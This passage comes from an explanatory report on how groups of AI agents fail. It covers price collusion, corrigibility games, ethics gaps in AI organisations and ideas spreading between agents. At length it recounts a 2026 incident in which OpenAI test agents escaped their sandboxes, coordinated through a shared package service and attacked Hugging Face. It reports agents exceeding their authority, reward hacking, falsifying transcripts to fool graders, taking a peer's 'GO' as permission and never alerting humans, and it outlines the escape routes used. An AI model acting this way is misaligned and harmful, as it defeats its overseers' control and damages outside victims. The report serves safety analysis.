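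These experiments can't be used to estimate a rate of collusion for real businesses because the results are sensitive to prompts. That sensitivity is also a concern, since a shop owner could raise the risk without knowing it. Fish and colleagues found that innocent-looking phrases had large effects, so checking an agent's instructions for mentions of price fixing would miss such cases.

### Telling collusion from ordinary price matching

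Three sellers with a cost of $10 might all charge $13 because they agreed to, or because each expects that a price cut would start a price war. They may also be copies of one model that all default to a 30% markup, in which case their prices are correlated even though none of them is responding to the others. Customers pay the same in each case, but the remedy differs. Using different models might remove the shared default but would not necessarily end an agreement.

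Price matching is especially ambiguous because it can be a sign of competition or a way to prevent it. A seller that cuts its price gets a week of extra sales if rivals take a week to match the cut, but if they match it within seconds, the seller gains almost nothing and earns less on every item from then on. Agents that constantly watch a public list of prices can therefore remove the reason to cut prices, even if none of them is patient enough to meet the threshold in the pricing game.

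How sellers respond to a price cut is better evidence of collusion than the price itself. In a simulation, a researcher can force one seller to charge less for a round and watch the others. Under ordinary competition, a rival that can still make a profit at the lower price has no reason to raise its price while others are undercutting it. In the Q-learning experiments, however, the programs retaliated and then returned to the high price together.

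## Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever all its members do. For example, if no agent in a company has the password to the payroll system, the agents can't open it together either, so this property composes. A spending limit of $1,000 per agent doesn't compose, because ten agents can together spend $10,000. Anderson argues that many properties developers rely on don't compose either. Researchers have studied whether corrigibility, refusal of harmful work and ethical restraint compose.

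### Why a single agent waits for approval

Work on corrigibility in groups builds on the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised in 2017 for one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. The agent and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 5 on average if the human always decides correctly, because the human approves the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −6. The agent therefore waits, even without a rule requiring it to.

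Real humans make mistakes, and the model represents this with a number β, which is larger for a less reliable human. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is willing to wait when:

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

An agent gains a lot by asking the human when it is very unsure about an action (a large σ), but when it is confident the action is good, it would rather act, because asking mainly gives the human a chance to refuse by mistake.

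### Two corrigible agents that stop asking

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extended this idea to two agents that can always ask a human for supervision. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed that two agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible together.

In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other campaign were cancelled. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with the first agent's number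 first.

| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent switches off, the first prefers waiting (expected payoff 0.49) to acting (0.48). But if the second agent waits, the first prefers acting (0.41) to waiting (0.39). The second agent then does better by acting too (0.10 against 0.03), and the first has no reason to go back to waiting. Both acting is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Yet each agent's expected payoff would be about 0.4 if both waited.

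The agents stop asking because each expects the other's campaign to lose money, and waiting would let the manager run that campaign alone. If the second campaign is already running, launching the first adds 0.4 times the first campaign's value and takes away 0.4 times the second's. The first agent estimates that this is worth 0.384 on average. The uncertainty is also smaller (σ² is 0.32), which lowers the limit for waiting to 0.16. The expected gain is above that limit, so the agent doesn't ask.

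If the campaigns had separate budgets and their values added up, the other campaign would add the same amount to each of an agent's options and so would not affect its choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of corrigible agents form a corrigible group. But a small departure from these conditions can break this result. Suppose an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4, and there is a bonus of 0.15 if both agents act. If the other agent acts, this agent's action adds 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so it acts without asking.

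The advertising example depends on a manager who often makes mistakes. With β at 1, the manager approves a campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, because the manager would pick the best option. The example also assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and keep their opposite opinions of the campaigns even though each knows what the other believes.

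Communication would help in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine the AI systems of two countries responding to a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both of the matching outcomes are stable. The group therefore isn't corrigible under the paper's definition, which requires waiting to be a best choice in every stable outcome. A credible promise to wait would solve this, because neither system would gain by breaking it. In the advertising example, the first agent would gain by breaking such a promise.

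A more basic limit of the result is that its agents defer only because they expect to gain by asking for approval. If a developer managed to train agents to wait for approval regardless of what they expected to gain, the result would not apply to them. It is a proof about idealised agents, not an estimate of how often groups of language models escape human control.

### Refusals that the group works around

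Whether a group of agents refuses an unethical job depends on what the others do when one refuses. Suppose five agents each refuse such a job 60% of the time, independently of one another, so any one of them working alone would go ahead 40% of the time. If a single refusal stops the job, the group goes ahead only 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If the others can carry on without the agent that refused, the job stops only when all five refuse, so the group goes ahead 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

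An agent also can't refuse work it doesn't recognise as harmful, so someone can get around refusals by splitting a harmful job into parts that each look harmless, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

### Organisations that act less ethically than one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with groups built on the same model, using 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten tasks, the agents had to write a consultant's proposal for a case based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as a bank increasing its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital system that could save money by leaving sepsis untreated.

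In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst emailed each other, and one wrote the final proposal. The single agent had to simulate the same discussion before writing its own proposal. A language model then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against ethical criteria adapted from the published principles Anthropic uses to train Claude.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisation. Some of that gap came from refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common with the single agent. Among proposals that carried out the task, the gap was still 2.27 points. In a task about increasing the use of a social media service, for example, the single agent averaged 6.53 and the organisation 3.41. The organisations scored higher on business goals.

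Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which kind of system had written each one, also found those from organisations less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The language model's scores for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger gap. The crowdworkers' scores reflect ordinary moral judgment, not expertise in ethics or law.

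Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the agents' messages. The first was the division of labour. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only made financial projections or searched the web contributed without considering them. The single agent saw the whole problem and always discussed ethics.

Poor coordination was the other cause. When consultancy agents objected or refused, their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails, so the final author was less likely to hear the objections. In the news project, one agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference.

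A newer model removed most of the gap, though not in every task. The table shows how much lower the organisations' ethics scores were than those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a group, so the gap between the two settings stayed the same. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The study shows that agents that act ethically alone can act less ethically as a group, but the large gap for Opus 4.1 is a poor guide to how current models behave.

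### How misbehaviour could spread

The consultancy's proposal could get worse without any of its agents becoming less ethical, but a group can also become unsafe because its members change. According to Anderson, this can happen in two ways. Agents may pick up bad ideas or behaviour from other agents, much as they pick up factual errors, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's codebase or a popular website, may make many agents misbehave at once. *Interactive Alignment* places the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in the first category, because agents there passed on goals through a shared message board.

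Anderson thinks both routes weaken a common argument for safety, that current models have no hidden goal they pursue in every situation. A group could still do serious damage if the same situation led all its members to misbehave together. Anderson accepts that this is less dangerous than agents secretly planning together.

Memory can make such changes last. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed 1,473 agents whose memory contained a planted goal and found that the goal was almost never lost over 15 steps. Replacing the model may not remove the danger. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a different model sometimes carried out a harmful goal that its predecessor had left in memory. Some models that rarely passed on such goals were more likely to act on one written by another model.

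### Spread by open persuasion

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that an agent adopts and then persuades other agents to adopt. They put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to spread an ideology through direct messages. The ideologies ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model had repeatedly rewritten the starting instructions and kept the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the ideology by the end.

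In one run, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned their coding tasks and began designing software to translate whale calls. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Even infected agents rarely took seriously harmful actions, although they often discussed converting or excluding colleagues that had not joined them.

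A second experiment tested whether ideas could travel further. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their saved files. Infected agents then met new ones. Many ideologies changed as they spread. For example, a message about American dominance became one about the type of computer system the agents ran on. Ideas kept their content better when agents copied them word for word.

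In this set-up, an idea that infects a new agent with probability p tends to spread to a growing number of agents if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. Ideas that called for a specific action infected the next agent 55% of the time when an agent had saved them in its standing instructions, so meeting two others would be enough. The rate was only 17% when the agent had saved them in another file, mostly because it ignored the file or forgot to pass the idea on. Letting agents rewrite their own standing instructions is therefore a considerable risk.

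Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless consider the danger "real but currently limited". A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, even when the researchers searched for messages that could overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the idea. Agents were less susceptible when they had a task or believed a message came from social media. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence of great success.

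Susceptibility also varied widely between models, and more capable models were not always safer. In the paired meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anderson suggests the low risk may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in a real group.

### Spread through hidden associations

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied how a preference can spread between agents without persuasion. Language models have accidental associations between unrelated things. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, is more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal when it has a preference for the number 613. The researchers told the first agent in a chain of six to love such a number and spread that love to the next agent. They discarded the few conversations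 that mentioned the associated animal, then asked each agent for its favourite animal.

Talking about any number affected the answers, so the fairest comparison is with random numbers. On average, numbers linked to lions made the first agent name the lion about 20 times as often as random numbers did, but they made the sixth agent name it only about twice as often. In the sixth agent, the effect was statistically significant for 3 of the 10 animals tested.

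The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In chains of three agents, the researchers compared numbers linked to true answers with numbers linked to false ones, using 684 questions about common misconceptions. Average accuracy differed by 1.0 percentage points at the first agent and by 0.4 points, or about three questions, at the third. Discussing either kind of number had a larger effect, lowering the third agent's accuracy to about 74%, compared with 78.7% for a model that had no such conversation. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the title with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits these results better.

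Papadopoulos and colleagues think companies can defend against such spread relatively easily, because a warned agent can recognise an attempt to recruit it. But Weckbecker and colleagues argue that their route gets past message filters, because the messages never mention the bias. Anderson agrees that this route would be much harder to filter.

Both may be right about the route they studied. An idea that spreads openly can be strong, but a filter can look for it. The hidden associations were harder to detect but weakened along the chain. These associations also differ from model to model, so a mixed group should be harder to influence through them. The agents in the experiment also openly praised a three-digit number, which a monitor could flag as odd even without knowing about the lion.

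### Six agents and twenty researchers

These experiments were tightly controlled. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents under looser conditions. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and shell access, which let them run commands on a computer. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and often tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also message it.

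Most of the reported failures needed only one agent and a person. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and claimed to have finished tasks when they had not. In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret from its owner, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher twice approved a drastic alternative, Ash reset its email set-up and lost access to its mail. It did not properly check that the secret was gone.

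Two of the reported failures clearly required several agents. In one, agents passed unsafe practices to one another, and in the other, they shared libellous claims. The researchers were looking for examples of what can go wrong, so the study can't show how often either happens. They had also given the agents unusually broad access and ignored the software's advice against letting several people use one agent. The *Agents of Chaos* project page lists six cases of safe behaviour alongside ten vulnerabilities. Humans started most of the agents' actions, so the study is stronger evidence about the dangers of giving one agent too much access than about what groups of agents do by themselves.

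## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack the company or to work together. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard the incident as the first real-world case of developers losing control of an AI system.

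Most of what we know comes from accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI explained in a technical report how the agents broke in and why its safeguards failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is shorter but quotes more of the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied how the agents worked together and why they joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had six days at OpenAI, relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and had to let OpenAI remove confidential details.

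### Notes in a shared package service

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). Many sandboxes had no internet access, so the agents got the ordinary software packages they needed from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally and that the agents shared.

On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

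By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information in the notes. An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their heavy use crashed Artifactory on 4 July.

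OpenAI then closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or why it mattered, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises OpenAI for missing several chances to spot the activity. The June alert looks like the worst failure, because the responders did spot the activity but the test kept running.

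### The attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. The instructions prohibited agents from using any other route.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. On 8 July, some of them regained internet access through Artifactory. That evening, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task found it could create folders that other agents could see. It had concluded that its task was impossible, so it put a request for help in a folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way.

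On 9 July, the agents took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, was running there, and later used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that had leaked onto the public internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal internal data. By that afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents had joined the attack.

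In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. OpenAI had not intervened, because it did not yet know about the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

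Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents attacking its own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory.

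On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and connected the two cases. Its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the break-in. It says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

### How isolated agents became a group

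About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced.

The agents with impossible tasks all wanted a way to pass anyway. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the software. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. An agent that had seen its calculated flag considered itself "poisoned", because the grader would find the evidence in its record. OpenAI did not run this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, and the attack did not improve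 their scores.

The agents divided up the work of fooling the imaginary check. PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger working budget. The newcomer gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that took them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned parts of it to different agents.

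The agents also developed rules. They could ask one another to hold off, veto a plan, or name one agent as the owner of a shared tool. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and invited vetoes, but went ahead after only about 40 seconds. Another complained that the others had ignored its requests to pause. Still, the agents coordinated far better than those that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested, which often failed to contact other agents listed in a directory. One likely reason is that the agents on the board knew they were stuck.

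*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) estimates that the hack would have cost between $150,000 and $1 million at consumer prices, so few people could casually run an operation of this size.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could learn how the grading worked and then use that knowledge itself. But an agent about to finish could leave behind a small program that reported to the board during grading, for other agents to use. The program might disrupt the grading and make the agent fail, and the agent would never see the result.

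Other volunteers disabled the software they were supposed to break into so that an easier version made by other agents might replace it. If the experiment failed, they had almost no chance of completing their task. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little working budget left. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the experiment could save "hundreds" of others. The first agent apparently did take part.

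The agents often sacrificed less than it seems. A poisoned agent believed it would fail whatever it did, so it thought it was giving up very little. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs removed its own shortly before submitting, because it thought the risk to its score was too high. But some agents gave up something they valued, including one that ended its run early with a very large budget left.

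### Tampering with records

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in doing this. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, such as the output of a command that had never run. All the false entries the researchers found were small tests. They found no case of an agent erasing anything already in its transcript, but could not rule it out.

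OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the investigators read, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. According to both reports, the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automated grader and rarely tried to deceive people.

### Why agents joined and whether any raised the alarm

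About 700 agents took part in the attack. During its busiest period, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the peak hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
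| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to learn about the grader for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions. The evidence better supports Wijk and colleagues' account, since many agents already had their flags, but the researchers did not check their labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, because the record of an earlier attempt might show both a solution and how the grader treated it.

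Leech and Fraser describe the 66 agents that aimed to get infrastructure or credentials as seeking power. That may go too far, because the label does not show whether access was the agents' final goal or a way to pass the test.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company. Then a fellow agent with no authority over it posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent accepted this as authorisation, against the limits its principal had set.

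A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. Leech and Fraser estimate that around 50 declined, but this is roughly the number of active agents that did not join, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Ethical concerns also limited some tactics. The agents dropped a plan to email the owner of a dataset after one of them vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Another agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials.

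No agent tried to warn a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting the problem was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in a log. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

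### The causes that investigators found

The first cause was that the agents were given tasks they could not solve. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

An unsolved task may still be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved using the intended weakness. If that estimate is right, models must already have obtained some of the answers by unintended routes.

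Second, OpenAI gave some agents very large working budgets to measure the most they could do, and many ran for days. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. A large budget helps with a hard task, but if the task is impossible, an agent can only use the extra time to delay giving up or to look for a way around the rules.

Third, training had rewarded some agents for breaking the rules. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, OpenAI told one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. It took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too.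 OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

Fourth, the agents seem to have carried over habits from multi-agent training. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without this tool found other ways to communicate during training. One might leave a note for its own use, and another would find it and realise that other agents were present. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI also trained the research model while the first message board existed, so the model may have learned from using it.

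These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the last two comes from searching old training records after the attack. That evidence shows the behaviour became more common, but it doesn't show how much the behaviour contributed to the attack. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the faulty rewards or the multi-agent training and give it the same tasks.

### A similar case with Mythos 5

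In early August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a related incident. Anderson recounts that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a real attack during a cybersecurity test, pressuring a volunteer who maintained an open-source project to accept malicious code. If the volunteer had agreed, the code could have reached everyone who used the project.

Copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs. They communicated through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. As with Artifactory, the testers had not intended these services to connect the agents, and removing an official message channel would not have stopped the agents from coordinating.

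Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that of the OpenAI agents, but it shows that the problem is not limited to one company's models. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models to work with subagents, which might explain the similarity, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. If models coordinate this way without such training, the problem will be harder to fix, because they may be learning to coordinate as a generally useful way to succeed.

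### Whether the group made its members worse

Anderson argues that being in a group made the agents behave worse, since some cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. But he also points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were already inclined to misbehave more than it led others to misbehave.

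Some evidence supports this second explanation. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, and most of the tasks they discussed there were ones no model had solved. Individual agents had also misused credentials before the group formed. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used a login that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed, apparently without encouragement from other agents.

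But agents that are willing to cheat on a test may not be willing to attack a company. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. This does not prove that the group changed any agent's standards, since the attack had also become more likely to succeed. The agent that stopped and then resumed when it saw "GO" is better evidence of influence, but it is a single case.

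Both explanations are probably partly right. Agents went to the board because they were looking for a way to cheat, and the other agents then influenced what some of them did. A direct test would give copies of the same model the same impossible tasks, with and without a message board, and compare how many attacked an outside system. Neither report includes such a comparison.

Working as a group also made the agents more capable of attacking, whether or not it made them more willing to. An agent that arrived on 11 July could use the group's stolen credentials and working attack tools, which it might never have obtained alone.

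### Whether such groups become more ambitious

Anderson also argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons:

- Formation: an ambitious goal takes more resources, so an agent that has one is more likely to need help and to recruit others.
- Drift: if an agent in the group acquires a more ambitious goal, it has more reason to seek influence, so that goal is more likely to spread.
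- Selection: shutdowns and accidents eliminate some groups, and those that survive will tend to be more persistent and better hidden.

The attack only partly supports this argument. The agents sought help after getting stuck, as the first point predicts. But they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their goal of passing a test was not ambitious.

There is less evidence of drift. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But although the group's methods became much more ambitious, Anderson acknowledges that it never moved on from trying to pass its tests.

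Anderson gives an example of selection: the agents set up a message board again after OpenAI wiped the first one. But the group does not seem to have survived in hiding. On 8 July, PHASEONE10841 started its board without knowing that other agents had set up a different one a few hours earlier. Agents in the same situation were apparently inventing the same solution independently.

A tendency to form groups could still survive in the model itself, because OpenAI trained it while the first board was in use. Anderson raises the related concern that records of such incidents will end up in the training data of future models, though he does not expect a large effect. The agents that regained access on 19 July relied on material that earlier agents had left behind, which suggests another way for a rogue group to have lasting effects.

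### OpenAI's defence and what it has changed

OpenAI's main defence is that the agents lacked the safeguards it uses for customers. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. When OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from its public products in tests after the attack, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

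These results are encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing about this attack, so the system may be worse at catching other kinds of misconduct. A 100-fold reduction may also not be enough when thousands of agents are running. It would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven, and it took only one agent to find the leaked logins and share them with the rest.

An alert also doesn't help if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on ways to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

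OpenAI has made several other changes:

- Isolation: stronger sandboxes, with two independent layers of network controls and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work.
- Monitoring: checks on the agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- Training: rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

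OpenAI also stopped using the research model and locked away the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly an ordinary one. OpenAI did slow down its research. Mowshowitz quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

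In a September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the attack to models that turned to misaligned strategies when their tasks were hard. The changes to training are therefore as important as the stronger sandboxes, because an agent that still turns to such strategies could find a different way out.

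Those changes could have side effects. Anderson warns that training agents to resist manipulation by other agents might also make them hold on to their current goals more firmly, which would make them less corrigible. OpenAI will have to train its agents to ignore a "GO" from another agent but still stop when the people in charge tell them to.

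## Designing a system so that failures stay contained

An organisation that runs every agent in a system can decide how the agents connect, what each may do and what happens when one goes wrong. It can reduce the chance that an error grows as it passes through the group by removing connections, making agents less likely to adopt what others tell them, or correcting errors faster. It can also limit the damage from errors that get through.

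A hypothetical insurer receives 400 storm claims a day. An intake agent reads the customer's documents, an assessment agent works out the payment, a checking agent reviews it and a payment agent sends the money. The agents exchange ordinary text, share a login and a folder of notes, and run on the same model. One morning the intake agent finds a notice from last year's storm, when the insurer waived the $500 excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays). It writes in the shared notes that storm claims have no excess. The assessment agent follows the notes, and the checking agent finds nothing wrong because it compares each payment with the same notes. By the time an accountant notices five days later, the insurer has overpaid 2,000 customers by a total of $1 million.

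### Fewer agents and fewer connections

The insurer may not need four agents. Reid and colleagues recommend first considering a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software calls a language model at set points. A model could read the repair invoice, and a program could look up the excess in the customer's policy and subtract it, so neither step would use an old notice.

If the job needs judgement at several steps, one agent may still do better than several, because each handover can lose information or pass on a mistake. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

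But a single agent needs access to everything the work requires. If it both reads letters from strangers and sends money, a malicious instruction in a letter could directly trigger a payment. An agent that serves many people may also mix up their information. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. Several agents therefore make sense when the work splits into parallel parts, or when some information or powers should be kept separate.

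The evidence on how to connect agents is mixed. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes tests of medical agents in which groups with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised groups absorbed local errors. The older study of faulty agents found that hierarchies were the most robust. These studies used different tasks and kinds of error, so neither settles which arrangement is best. The danger of a shared pool fits what Xie and colleagues found when all the agents read one conversation, so the insurer's shared notes are a good connection to remove.

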